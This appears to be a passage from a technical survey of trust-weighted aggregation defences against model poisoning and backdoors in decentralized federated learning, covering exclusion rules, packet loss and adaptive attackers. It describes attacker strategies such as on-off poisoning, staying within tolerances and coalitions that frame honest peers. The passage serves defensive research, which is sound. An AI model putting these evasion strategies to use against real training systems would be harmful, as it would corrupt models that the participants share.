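*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an alternative to capping, also for learning with a server. The server gives each value it receives for a parameter a weight equal to data size times trust. It then sorts the values and takes the weighted median, which is the value at which the cumulative weight first reaches half the total. Suppose four neighbours with trust 0.85 send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a fifth with trust 0.10 sends 100. The weighted average is 3.8, but the weighted median is 1.0.

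Trust weights also help the median when most neighbours are malicious. If two honest neighbours send 0.9 and 1.0 and three malicious ones send 100, the plain median is 100. If each honest neighbour has a trust score of 0.85 and each malicious one has 0.10, the malicious neighbours hold only 15% of the weight, and the weighted median is 1.0. The weighted median still discards the values of an honest minority, so the only peer with data for a rare class has little effect on it.

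### Soft weights and exclusion

A peer can exclude a distrusted neighbour altogether instead of reducing its weight. The table shows the fifth neighbour's contribution under each rule, in units of a normal update. An attacker sends 100 units and an honest neighbour sends 1. The other four neighbours still have a trust score of 0.85.

| Rule | Attacker with trust 0.10 | Attacker with trust 0.60 | Honest neighbour with trust 0.10 |
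|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Trust weights | 2.9 | 15 | 0.029 |
| Exclusion below 0.5, equal weights for the rest | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Trust weights, size capped at 1 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.029 |
| Exclusion below 0.5, then trust weights, size capped at 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Exclusion works better than soft weights when the score is right. If an attacker scores just above the cut-off, exclusion does not remove it, and only the cap prevents serious damage. If an honest neighbour has a very low score, both rules lose nearly all of its contribution. The rules differ more for an honest neighbour with a middling score. At a trust of 0.45, soft weights would still give it 12% of the weight in the average, while exclusion would give it none.

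Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, argue for soft weights because they keep the contributions of honest newcomers and reduce an attacker's influence gradually. Their system uses the same rule as Gholami and colleagues, with a Beta score that fades by a factor of 0.95. They tested it on small colour photographs with a fifth of the training machines reversing the sign of their updates. Accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 77.3% without an attack and 71.4% for BALANCE, which excludes neighbours outright. They call the improvement over BALANCE modest, and it comes from single runs.

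Choosing partners by trust made a larger difference. In each round, the system selects 100 of 200 machines to train, based on hardware, workload, network delay and trust. In a test where a fifth of the machines were unreliable, 91.9% of rounds finished without lowering accuracy, about 9 percentage points more than when the system selected by hardware alone. The scores of reliable and unreliable machines took about 50 rounds to separate, and until then the weighting performed like a plain average. Excluding machines based on the same scores would have had the same problem.

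Excluding peers can do more harm than the attack when their data differ greatly. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment with ten peers that each held images of a single digit. One peer swapped its labels, so that a 2 became a 7. In one of the two networks tested, a plain average with Metropolis weights was more accurate than five robust rules, and it also performed well in the other. Swapped labels are a mild attack, since the malicious peer still trains normally and sends a model of ordinary size.

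Several systems combine the two approaches. Shrestha and Joshi first reject updates that are extreme compared with the others, then weight the rest by trust. Biswas and colleagues reclassify a trusted neighbour as suspected after a set number of consecutive rejections, reject everything it sends while it is suspected, and may later eject it.

Requiring several rejections in a row protects honest neighbours only if the test is fairly accurate. If three in a row make a neighbour a suspect, an honest neighbour that the test wrongly rejects 10% of the time has about an 8% chance of becoming one within 100 rounds. Shrestha and Joshi's screening rejected 23% of honest updates on very uneven data, and at that rate the chance is about 60%.

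Picking neighbours at random according to trust, as DeFTA does, keeps an attacker out of most rounds but gives it a large weight when the peer does pick it. In the earlier example, the malicious neighbour had a 1.1% chance of being picked. If the peer makes two choices per round and the scores stay the same, the attacker has about a 90% chance of being picked at least once in 100 rounds, and one extreme model can make training fail.

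### A backdoor that trust slowed but did not stop

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, measured how much weight a soft trust rule leaves to attackers. In their setting, which has a server, ten participants with uneven data adapted an image model to recognise sketches by training only its last layer. Each malicious participant added a small white pattern to a fifth of its sketches and labelled those sketches as donuts.

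The defence was FLTrust, in which the server keeps a small clean dataset, here 1,000 sketches. In each round:

1. The server trains on its own sketches to get a reference update.
2. It scores each participant's update by its cosine similarity to the reference, and replaces negative scores with zero.
3. It rescales every update to the length of the reference.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the scores as weights and ignoring data size.

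Backdoor success in the table is the share of non-donut sketches with the pattern that the final model, after 50 rounds, classified as donuts.

| Malicious participants | Mean trust, honest | Mean trust, malicious | Malicious share of weight, plain average | Malicious share of weight, FLTrust | Backdoor success, plain average | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 34% | 18% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
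| 5 of 10 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 50% | 27% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | none | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested participants that labelled circles as donuts. Across both attacks, the average trust score was between 0.38 and 0.43 for honest participants and between 0.16 and 0.29 for malicious ones. FLTrust never gave any participant a weight of zero, because most of a malicious participant's data were clean and its update mostly pointed in the right direction. When half the participants were malicious, backdoor success rose from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50, the final round.

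Backdoor success fell much more than the attackers' weight did. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute the difference to the rescaling, which is further evidence that weights need a limit on size.

Differences this small need to be amplified before the scores can serve as weights. With five malicious participants, cubing the average scores would cut the attackers' share from 27% to about 5%. But an honest participant that scored 0.30 because its data was unusual would get about a third of the weight of one that scored 0.43, instead of 70%. A cut-off at 0.30 would have separated the two groups' averages, but the server could not have known that value in advance, and individual scores vary around the average.

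A peer that used its own held-out data as the reference, as in *TrustGraph-DFL*, would give lower scores to honest neighbours with a different mix of data.

### Three gates before any weight

DMTT, the method of Vaishnav and colleagues for moving devices, gives a neighbour no weight unless its model passes three tests, or gates:

- **Usefulness.** The neighbour's MURMURA score, which combines accuracy and uncertainty on the device's own data, must be at least 0.6 times the score of the device's own model.
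- **Trust.** The neighbour's trust score, which depends on the accuracy of its reports about the network, must be at least 0.25.
- **Size.** The neighbour's model must be at most five times as long as the device's own.

The device ranks its reachable neighbours by 0.4 × usefulness + 0.3 × trust + 0.2 × link reliability − 0.1 × communication cost, and works with at most five. This score cannot replace the gates. A neighbour with a worthless model, perfect trust and a perfect link would score 0.5 before subtracting communication cost, while a good honest neighbour would score about 0.85. If the device used these scores as weights, the worthless model would get more than half as much weight as the good one.

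Each gate also misses attacks that another one stops. Suppose the device's own model has an uncertainty of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.9, so it scores 0.86 and the usefulness gate is at 0.51. A model made of large random numbers tends to be confident about everything, so its uncertainty is near 0. With six possible activities, it is right about one time in six and scores about 0.58, which passes the usefulness gate, but the size gate stops it. The size gate is far too loose to serve as a cap, though. If the device's model has length 10, the size gate lets in a model of length 50 that points the opposite way. At a weight of 10%, that model would shift the device's model by 6, or 60% of its length. A cap on the distance from the device's own model would be much tighter.

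In simulations with 100 devices, between 10% and 80% of them malicious, the gates kept the malicious devices' total weight at zero. These devices were easy to identify because they sent models with heavy random noise.

Even so, collaboration did not always help. On smartphone motion data, devices training alone reached an accuracy of about 0.92. DMTT reached 0.960 with 10% malicious devices and 0.936 with 30%, but only 0.88 to 0.91 with 40% to 60%. Vaishnav and colleagues describe DMTT as beating the local-only baseline at every tested share of malicious devices, but it did so only on their other dataset, which covers twelve activities. Since malicious models had no weight, the loss on the smartphone data probably came from averaging with the few remaining honest neighbours, whose data differed.

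### The weight of a peer's own model

A peer can limit that loss through the weight it keeps for its own model. Dividing by the sum of the scores, as Gholami and colleagues' rule does, discards their overall level. If five neighbours all have a trust score of 0.05, each gets a weight of 20%, the same as if they all scored 0.85. The last row of the FLTrust table shows the same effect, since the scores there average 0.25 but malicious participants hold all the weight.

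In MURMURA, which DMTT extends, Rangwala and colleagues fix the weight of each peer's own model at $\omega = 0.5$ and divide the other half among the accepted neighbours in proportion to their scores. If no neighbour passes, the peer keeps its own model unchanged. Rangwala and colleagues suggest setting $\omega$ below 0.3 when peers hold similar data and above 0.7 when the data are very different. When they varied $\omega$ from 0.3 to 0.9, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.5 percentage points on smartphone motion data and 3.7 on heart-rate data, where $\omega$ had the largest effect of the four settings they tested.

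A fixed $\omega$ has a drawback when few neighbours pass. Five equally trusted neighbours get 10% each, but if four of them fail, the remaining one gets 50%. If that one is malicious, excluding the others has made the attack stronger. The peer can avoid this by adding the weight of distrusted neighbours to its own model instead of sharing it among the rest:

$$w_{ij}=(1-\omega)\,\frac{D_j\,t_{ij}}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}D_k},\qquad w_{ii}=1-\sum_{j\in N(i)}w_{ij}$$

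Excluded neighbours get $t_{ij}=0$, but their data sizes still count in the sum. With $\omega = 0.5$ and the five neighbours from the first example, the trusted ones get 8.5% of the weight each, the distrusted one gets 1%, and the peer's own model gets 65%. If only one trusted neighbour is left, it still gets 8.5%, and the peer's own weight rises to 91.5%.

The peer is then training almost alone. That did little harm in the smartphone experiment, but a peer that holds images of a single digit would learn to label every image as that digit. A high own weight also makes poison already in the peer's model last longer. If the neighbours' models are clean and averaging is the only correction, the damage halves in one round with an own weight of 0.5 but takes about seven rounds to halve with 0.9.

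### Cutting the network into parts

Exclusion also affects peers that had no part in the decision, because models reach distant peers through the ones in between. In a ring of 20 honest peers, cutting any two links splits the ring into two groups that can no longer learn from each other. If each link has a 5% chance of being cut by mistake, the ring splits about 26% of the time. He and colleagues point out that once the honest peers are no longer connected, training on all their data is impossible.

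Vaishnav and colleagues think such a split can be useful. They expect strict screening to divide the network into groups with compatible data, and their analysis treats each group as training for its own goal. The split does not help when the aim is to train one shared model.

Exclusion can also be one-way. If A excludes B but B still accepts A's models, only B learns from the other. An honest peer that all its neighbours exclude can therefore end up with a good model, but no other peer learns from its rare examples.

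A peer can keep such a link open by giving a doubtful neighbour a small weight and a tight cap. With a weight of 2% and a cap of one normal update, the neighbour can move the peer's model by at most 2% of a normal update per round. An attacker that pushes in the same direction for 100 rounds could move the model by up to two normal updates, or less if honest neighbours pull it back. This risk is reasonable for a neighbour whose data may simply be unusual, but not for one that has sent an enormous update or conflicting models.

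## Telling packet loss from misbehaviour

The steps so far assume that a peer has an update from every neighbour. On wireless or busy links, some updates arrive late, arrive incomplete or never arrive. To the receiver, an honest peer on a poor connection looks the same as a malicious peer that sends nothing. Gholami and colleagues give no rule for this case, since every peer in their algorithm receives its neighbours' messages.

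Large models make the problem worse. A model with 1.66 million parameters takes about 6.6 megabytes, or roughly 4,400 packets of 1,500 bytes. If the network loses one packet in a thousand, the whole model gets through only about 1% of the time. Most internet traffic avoids this with TCP, a protocol in which the receiver confirms which data has arrived and the sender resends the rest. Resending takes time, so a peer still has to decide how long to wait. UDP, a lighter protocol, sends each packet once and doesn't check whether it arrived.

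### What loss does to the running score

If a peer counts every missing update as a bad verdict, the share of lost messages replaces $p$ in the long-run formula for the Beta score. An honest neighbour's score then settles at 0.647 if its link loses 10% of messages, and at 0.5, the score of an unknown newcomer, if the link loses 20%. With a cut-off at 0.5, the peer would exclude a neighbour with 20% loss in about half of all rounds.

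Packet loss reduces the neighbour's influence both by lowering its trust and by stopping some of its updates from arriving. At 10% loss, its trust is about three quarters of the usual 0.857 and only 90% of its updates arrive, so it has about 68% of the influence of an equally honest neighbour on a perfect link. If the test also wrongly rejects 10% of the updates that do arrive, 19% of verdicts are bad and the trust score settles at 0.51.

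Real packet losses often come in bursts, for instance when a device moves out of range. Ten missed rounds in a row lower a neighbour's score from 0.857 to 0.15, and it then takes eleven good rounds for the score to rise back above 0.5.

In a test by Jia and colleagues, unreliable machines failed 40% of the time. Their scores fell below 0.40, while those of reliable machines rose above 0.85. The chart's caption calls the unreliable machines Byzantine. Treating them as Byzantine does no harm when the score only decides which machines get work, because an unreliable machine is a poor choice whatever the cause, but the score is misleading as a measure of malice.

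### Four policies for a missing update

When an expected update doesn't arrive, a peer can count that as bad evidence, ignore it, let trust decay gently, or record it in a separate score for the link. The table compares these options using the forgetting factors from the running example, 0.8 for good evidence and 0.95 for bad, and assumes a test that never misjudges an update that arrives. The caught attacker in the last column has a long record of poisoning and starts with a trust score of 0.045.

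| Policy | Honest, 10% lost | Honest, 20% lost | Good neighbour after 5 silent rounds | Caught attacker after 50 silent rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count silence as bad | 0.647 | 0.500 | 0.323 | 0.045 |
| Ignore silence | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.045 |
| Decay: both Beta counts fade | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.725 | 0.283 |
| Decay: multiply the score by 0.8 (DFL-C) | 90% of normal | 80% of normal | 33% of normal | Near 0 |
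| Separate link score | 0.857 (link 0.90) | 0.857 (link 0.80) | 0.857 (link 0.59) | 0.045 (link 0.01) |

**Counting missing updates as misbehaviour** leaves an attacker nothing to gain by withholding them, but it penalises honest peers with poor connections and lets an outsider damage an honest peer's reputation by blocking its traffic. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, studied such blocking in a system with a server. On a text-classification task, blocking the updates of five chosen participants cut accuracy on one class from 87% to 17%. If the server had also lowered those participants' trust scores for their missing updates, the damage would have continued after the blocking stopped. Their defence instead asks participants whose past updates were useful to take part more often, which brought accuracy on that class to 96%.

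Some systems treat lateness as a sign of attack. In *RepuNet* (Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues, 2025), each peer scores its neighbours on how similar their models are to its own, what fraction of the parameters changed, how late the models arrived and how many messages they sent. Late models can be out of date and slow everyone's progress, and a flood of messages can clog the network. RepuNet lowers scores gradually and lets a neighbour recover, which limits the harm to honest peers. But arrival time alone can't distinguish a slow peer from one that is delaying on purpose.

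**Ignoring silence** fully protects honest peers from penalties for packet loss, but it lets an attacker escape judgement by staying silent. A peer that has earned a score of 0.857 keeps it for as long as it sends nothing, and can return with a poisoned update at full weight. Meanwhile it can still receive its neighbours' models without contributing its own. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot swarm that works this way. Each robot starts with 21 tokens, pays five to submit a model, and loses them if the model is an outlier. A robot that doesn't submit a model keeps its tokens.

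In DFL-C, Li and colleagues let trust decay gradually so that peers with temporary delays keep some of it. DFL-C multiplies a peer's score by 0.8 for each round in which its update is not in the common set, so five missed rounds leave 0.33 of the score. The peer then needs about nine good rounds to regain 90% of its usual score.

A missing update gets the same penalty as a received update of almost zero quality. A poisoner therefore can't protect its score by staying silent, but in any single round an honest peer with a broken link loses as much as a poisoner does.

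With the Beta score, a peer can instead let both the good and bad counts fade during silence, without adding a verdict. A good neighbour's score then drifts towards 0.5, so a peer that has been silent for a long time is eventually treated like a new one. But bad records fade too, and the caught attacker's score rises from 0.045 to 0.28 after 50 silent rounds and to 0.47 after 100. Fading only the good count during silence and freezing the bad one prevents this. The attacker then stays at 0.045, and the honest scores in the table do not change.

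**Keeping a separate link score** avoids mixing the two questions. In DMTT, Vaishnav and colleagues have each device track the reliability of its link to each neighbour with a moving average:

$$\hat p_{ij} \leftarrow 0.9\,\hat p_{ij} + 0.1\,\text{ack}_{ij}$$

Here $\text{ack}_{ij}$ is 1 if communication with the neighbour recently succeeded and 0 if it failed. If a link works 90% of the time, its score settles around 0.9 and usually stays between about 0.83 and 0.97. The link score makes up a fifth of the total score a device uses to choose partners, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers a neighbour's total by 0.08, when a good neighbour's total is roughly 0.85. The device therefore prefers neighbours it can reach, without treating the others as dishonest.

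Packet loss can still affect DMTT's trust score, which depends on the neighbour lists that devices report. If B's message reaches A but A's message never reaches B, an honest B may leave A off its list, and A would count this as a lie. If that happened in 10% of rounds, B's trust would settle around 0.9, still far above the 0.25 that DMTT requires.

A link score also helps the peer judge whether a neighbour's sudden silence is unusual for that link. On a link that normally loses 10% of messages at random, seven or more losses in 20 rounds happen about 0.2% of the time. An honest device that moves out of range would also go silent, so the peer should temporarily lower the neighbour's weight rather than record bad behaviour.

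For most networks, the best choice is a separate link score combined with a trust score in which only the good count fades when no messages arrive. The trust score of an honest neighbour that loses 10% of its messages and fails the test on 10% of the rest then settles at about 0.63, compared with 0.65 on a perfect link.

### Mistaking a bad link for selfishness

Herath and colleagues define a neighbour's sharing rate as the fraction of a peer's requests that the neighbour has answered. It is meant to catch selfish peers, which take models but rarely send any. The rate counts only models that arrive, so a lost model lowers it just as a refusal does.

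In the experiments, each peer requests eight models per round and an honest peer sends at most five. If requests spread evenly, an honest peer answers five of every eight, a sharing rate of 62.5%. A selfish peer that sends only three models has a rate of 37.5%, the same as an honest peer whose link loses 40% of its replies.

The sharing rate affects which neighbours a peer asks for a model and the order in which it answers requests. A neighbour on a bad link is therefore less likely to be asked, and its own requests go to the back of the queue. The rate never discounts old losses, and a neighbour that receives fewer requests has fewer chances to improve its rate. Herath and colleagues tested selfish peers but not packet loss.

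Explicit refusals would let a peer tell a full queue from silence, but not selfishness from packet loss, because a selfish peer can always claim that its model was lost in transit.

### Lost and stale opinions

Loss also affects the step in which peers combine their scores. In the earlier example, honest C rates B at 0.85, the liar D reports 0, and A's weighted average gives B a score of 0.66. If C's message goes missing, the result depends on how A fills the gap:

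- If A averages only the opinions that arrived, D's lie gets all the weight and B's score is 0.
- If A treats the missing opinion as a 0, B's score is also 0.
- If A reuses C's last report or substitutes its own first-hand score for B, B's score stays at 0.66.

With 10% packet loss, there is a 27% chance that C's message is lost in at least one of three averaging rounds. A peer that averages only the messages it receives would therefore often give a lying peer full control.

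A peer that waits for every neighbour's opinion is slowed down because lost messages have to be resent. With ten neighbours and 10% loss, all ten opinions arrive at the first attempt 35% of the time. This happens in three successive rounds of averaging only 4% of the time.

Reusing old reports avoids the wait but can hide a change of behaviour. Suppose D has a long good record with C and then sends C three bad updates. C's trust in D falls from 0.857 to 0.480, but if C's new reports are lost, A keeps using 0.857. Gholami and colleagues list the freshness of trust estimates as an open problem and suggest measuring it by age of information, the time since the sender produced the newest information the receiver holds.

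A peer could apply this idea by attaching a round number to each opinion and multiplying the opinion's weight by 0.8 for every round of age. On its own, this discount favours the peers with the best connections. If C's opinion of B is five rounds old and D's lie is new, D's share of the weight rises from 23% to 47%, and B's score falls to 0.45. If A instead transfers C's lost weight to A's own first-hand evidence, B's score stays at 0.66.

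Peers should also keep connection problems out of the scores they share. Link quality depends on the pair of peers, so B may have a poor link to A and a perfect one to C. If A penalises B for missing messages and reports a score of 0.5, C lowers its own score for B, even though B has never missed a round with C. RepuNet has this weakness because its scores include arrival delay and each peer sends its scores to all its neighbours every round.

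### Averaging incomplete models

Training itself copes well with lost messages if every peer is honest. Ye, Liang and Li (2021), in *Decentralized Federated Learning with Unreliable Communications*, designed a method called Soft-DSGD that sends models over UDP and never resends anything. Each device splits its model into packets and broadcasts them. A receiver discards damaged packets and fills every gap with its own parameters, which gives the update

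$$\theta_i^{\text{new}}=\theta_i+\sum_{j}w_{ij}\,m_{ij}\odot(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is a list with a 1 for each parameter that arrived from $j$ and a 0 for each one that did not, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. On average, a link that delivers a share $p$ of its packets acts like a perfect link with weight $p\,w_{ij}$. For example, a neighbour with a 20% weight and an 80% delivery rate has an effective weight of 16%, and the other 4% stays with the receiver's own model.

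Ye and colleagues prove that training with packet loss converges at the same long-run rate as training with perfect links. With $N$ devices and $T$ rounds, the bound on the average squared gradient shrinks like $1/\sqrt{NT}$ in both cases. Packet loss only makes the other terms in the bound larger. The proof assumes that links fail independently and that each link's reliability is constant and the same in both directions.

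The Soft-DSGD experiments simulated 16 devices at random positions, training an image classifier on small colour photographs. A link between devices 0.4 units apart delivered 70% of its data, and longer links delivered less. The experiments compared Soft-DSGD with ordinary decentralized training over TCP, which used only links above a chosen reliability. Soft-DSGD learned about as fast per pass over the data as TCP training with a threshold of 50%, and much faster than with a threshold of 70%. It also needed fewer rounds of communication. With the delivery rate at 0.4 units cut to 30%, the links that TCP training could use no longer connected the whole network, but Soft-DSGD still worked.

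### Judging an incomplete model

Filling gaps with zeros can also make honest models look malicious in the tests from the first step. Suppose a neighbour's model is identical to the peer's own, but a tenth of its parameters are lost. The filled-in model then differs from the peer's own by about 32% of the model's length ($\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.32$), more than BALANCE's first-round limit of 30%.

Filling the gaps with the peer's own parameters has the opposite effect, because every missing parameter contributes a distance of zero. If half of a model arrives, its measured distance shrinks to about 71% of the true value. In the earlier example, two honest models with a million parameters were 10 apart, and an attack that shifted a hundred parameters by 0.5 raised the distance to 11.2. An attacker who sends only those hundred parameters can reduce the distance to 5, so the poisoned fragment looks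 more honest than a complete honest model but does as much harm as before.

The peer can prevent this by multiplying the distance limit by $\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the share of the parameters that arrived. An honest fragment of a hundred parameters would be about 0.1 away, so the attacker's 5 stands out. This also works for honest losses, because Ye and colleagues assign parameters to packets at random and the ones that arrive are therefore a fair sample of the whole model. If too little arrives to judge reliably, the peer should record no verdict and leave the fragment out of its average.

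Gholami and colleagues' movement test needs both a neighbour's current model and its previous one. At 10% loss, both arrive only 81% of the time. If the peer fills a gap with the neighbour's last model, the two distances the test compares are equal, so the neighbour automatically passes, even if it sent nothing.

### Assumptions about delivery

Li and colleagues explicitly assume that messages in DFL-C may be delayed by any amount but always arrive eventually. A peer therefore can't know how long to wait, so the protocol continues without the slowest peers. Li and colleagues also list withholding updates as a possible attack. With ten peers, three of them malicious, the protocol needs seven updates. If three honest peers are slow, those seven can include updates from all three malicious peers, which raises the malicious share from 30% of peers to 43% of the updates used.

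Pacheco and colleagues face the same trade-off. Their 15 robots communicate within 2.5 metres and share a model through a blockchain, which updates the model once seven robots have submitted acceptable versions. Requiring more submissions would let disconnected robots hold up training, while requiring fewer would make it easier for malicious robots to form a majority. If seven robots are faulty and the system rejects their models, only eight remain, so training stops whenever two of those are out of contact. Disconnected robots may also train on an outdated shared model.

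In one of the simulated attacks, a malicious robot imitates staleness by submitting the previous shared model unchanged, which slows training. The system accepted most of these submissions. When there were up to three such robots, they lost tokens in the ranking of submissions, but when there were five or more, they tended to gain tokens.

DMTT allows for lost messages. Its devices start each round at a fixed clock time, use whatever has arrived by the end of the round, and drop neighbours they have not heard from for too long. Soft-DSGD assumes only that each link delivers messages with a fixed probability.

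The table shows which combinations of unreliable communication and misbehaviour researchers have tested.

| Work | Communication | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Random loss at several rates | None |
| Vaishnav and colleagues | Links that change as devices move | Poisoned models, false reports about neighbours |
| Pacheco and colleagues | Short-range links between moving robots | Random, stale and imitated models |
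| Li and colleagues | Different training speeds, in a separate test without attackers | Poisoned and conflicting updates |
| Marroqui Penalva and colleagues | Delays and floods caused by attackers | Poisoned models |
| Severi and colleagues (with a server) | Updates blocked by an attacker | Poisoned models |

None of these experiments increases random packet loss while some peers in a serverless network poison their models. The main experiments of Vaishnav and colleagues come closest, but a device in them can reach about half of the other 99 at any time, so it can easily replace a neighbour that moves away. In a sparse network with few replacements, it remains untested whether a trust threshold strict enough to exclude poisoners would also exclude honest peers on poor links.

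## Attackers who adapt to the scoring

An attacker that knows its neighbours keep scores can change when it poisons, how strongly, with whom and under what name. In most of the experiments described so far, attackers misbehaved in every round and made no effort to hide, which makes them the easiest to detect by scoring. Jia and colleagues, for example, analysed only attackers that are malicious throughout, and acknowledge that one that builds up a good score first would take longer to catch.

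### Poisoning only some of the time

In an on-off attack, a peer poisons in some rounds and behaves well in the others to repair its score. With the forgetting factors from the running example and a test that makes no errors, an attacker that poisons one round in ten has a long-run score of 0.647 and about three quarters of an honest peer's weight. Poisoning one round in four lowers the score to 0.44 and the weight to about half an honest peer's.

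Those scores are averages over good and bad rounds. A peer updates an attacker's score before setting the weights, so the score is lowest in the rounds when the attacker poisons. The influence in the table is calculated from these lower scores, and is the attacker's total weight across the poisoned rounds in a run of 100. One round at an honest peer's full weight counts as 1, so an attacker that poisoned every round would reach 100 without trust scores.

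| Rounds poisoned | Score in a poisoned round | Influence, soft weights | Influence, cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 in 7 | 0.52 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.40 | 11.7 | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.22 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Every round | 0.045 | 5.3 | 0 |

Under soft weights, an attacker does better by poisoning every second round than by poisoning every round, but it still gets only 13% of the influence it would have without scores. With the cut-off, it can poison at most one round in seven.

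A peer can remove even this influence by rejecting any update that fails the test, however good the sender's score. The score then matters only for the poisoned updates that the test misses. If the test catches half of all poisoned updates, an attacker that poisons one round in ten gets a bad verdict in 5% of rounds. Its score stays around 0.74, so the poisoned updates that get through carry almost 90% of an honest peer's weight. The rule also discards honest updates that the test fails by mistake, which happens often on very uneven data.

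When several attackers switch on and off independently, the number of poisoned updates changes from round to round. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that this undermines filters built for a fixed share of attackers. Suppose a peer has ten neighbours, four of them malicious, and each of the four poisons in half of all rounds at random. If the peer's filter drops the two worst updates, three or four attackers are active in 31% of rounds and some poisoned updates get through. In another 31%, at most one is active and the filter drops honest updates. Their defence uses a server that already knows at least two participants to be honest and uses the distance between their updates to judge the rest. A peer without a server doesn't meet that requirement, because it can be sure only of its own honesty.

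Scoring generally does well in experiments where attackers change their behaviour, but the patterns tested are simple. In the server-based setting of *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (2019), a worker did six tasks well to raise its reputation and then misbehaved. Its score began to fall under all three scoring schemes tested. In *Dynamic behavior assessment protocol for secure Decentralized Federated Learning* (Khan, Gomes and Svetinovic, 2023), peers judged one another by the quality of their gradients, and 10% to 40% of them changed their behaviour during training. The protocol found and removed these peers within two rounds. Removing peers that quickly is safe only if the test rarely misjudges honest ones.

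An attacker can also earn trust in one kind of work and exploit it in another. *MultiRepFL*, a student project, gave each participant a separate reputation for each type of task and tested this against attackers that switched between types. Separate reputations cut the rate at which attackers were selected for the tasks they targeted from 67.5% to 27%. But evidence builds up more slowly, because each score draws on only part of a participant's record.

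### Staying within the tolerance

Honest updates differ from one another, so every test has to accept a range of them, and an attacker can send the most harmful update within that range. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the system scored every machine, and attackers who reversed the sign of their updates lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. When the same number of attackers instead estimated the natural spread of honest updates and kept their own close to it, accuracy fell by 10 points, to 67.3%. The system still beat Krum, a filter without memory, which reached 58.4%.

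Small pushes can add up if they always point the same way. Suppose a peer gives a malicious neighbour a weight $w$ and caps its update at length $c$, and the rest of training undoes a share $h$ of the accumulated shift in each round. The shift then grows until it reaches

$$x = \frac{w\,c}{h}$$

With $w = 0.1$ and $c$ equal to one normal update, the shift settles at half a normal update if $h$ is 20%, and at ten normal updates if $h$ is 1%. Training on honest data strongly counteracts an untargeted attack, because the damage raises the loss on that data. It counteracts a backdoor much less, since honest peers have no examples with the trigger. Averaging with clean neighbours still weakens the backdoor, but the effect shrinks as those neighbours pick up the backdoor themselves.

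Raynal and colleagues showed that an attacker can ruin every peer's model even when the size of each update is limited. They attacked the clipping method of He and colleagues, which sets such a limit but does not score peers. Eight honest peers trained models to recognise handwritten digits in a network with one attacker, with the classes divided unevenly. The attacker sent each neighbour a different update to pull the whole network towards a useless model with every parameter at zero. Accuracy was between 63% and 87% without the attack, depending on the network and the clipping radius. The attack reduced it to 9.8%, the level of guessing, in every setting. All the peers reached the attacker's model within 150 passes over the data.

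Raynal and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see every message in the network, which they consider unrealistic. To control a single victim, however, an attacker only has to receive the same updates as the victim, which it can do by connecting to all of the victim's neighbours. Raynal and colleagues did not test trust scores. A loss test would probably have caught their attack, because its target was an all-zero model, which does badly on any peer's held-out data. But a backdoored target model with good accuracy on ordinary data might pass.

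A limit that adapts to what peers observe can also move in the attacker's favour. The attack worked faster with the clipping radius that He and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds than with a fixed one, because that radius grows with the distance between models and the attacker was driving them apart. RepuNet, by Marroqui Penalva and colleagues, has a similar weakness in its test of the fraction of parameters a neighbour has changed. The limit is 1.05 times the sum of the mean and standard deviation of past values. A neighbour that has always changed 10% of its parameters can therefore change up to 10.5% without penalty, and each round it spends near the limit raises the limit a little.

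Peers can respond by tightening the tolerance, but they then benefit less from training together. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, note that as the clipping radius approaches zero, every peer ends up training alone. A tighter tolerance also weakens privacy, because a model that takes little from others retains more information about its owner's data, and the owner sends that model to all its neighbours.

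Peers can also make it harder for an attacker to find out which updates will pass. The commitments in Abed and colleagues' PoCQ do this by making an attacker choose its update before it can see the honest ones from the same round. But attackers in Jia and colleagues' experiment estimated the spread of honest updates from their own updates before poisoning them, and PoCQ cannot prevent that.

Running averages like those of Karimireddy and colleagues make it easier to spot an attacker who steadily pushes the model in one direction. When peers hold different kinds of data, though, honest neighbours also push steadily in their own directions, so a peer would have to tell an attack from a difference in data.

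A test designed for whole models can fail when peers send only parts. In some systems, each peer protects its privacy by sending every neighbour a different piece of its model. *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (Donev, 2025) tested defences in this setting, with three neighbours per peer, each receiving a third of the parameters, and about 19% of peers malicious. Sentinel stopped neither a backdoor attack nor an attack with swapped labels. Clipping the size of updates reduced the damage but noticeably lowered the accuracy of the final model.

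### Coalitions

Attackers who work together can make the scoring penalize honest peers. Suppose a peer compares its four neighbours with one another, and three of them send nearly identical poisoned models. The honest neighbour is then the outlier and fails the test every round. Its score falls to 0.045 while the attackers keep theirs at 0.857, so its share of the weight drops from 25% to 1.7%. Because scores carry over between rounds, the attackers keep their advantage even if some of them later stop sending models, whereas without memory they would have to win the comparison again each round.

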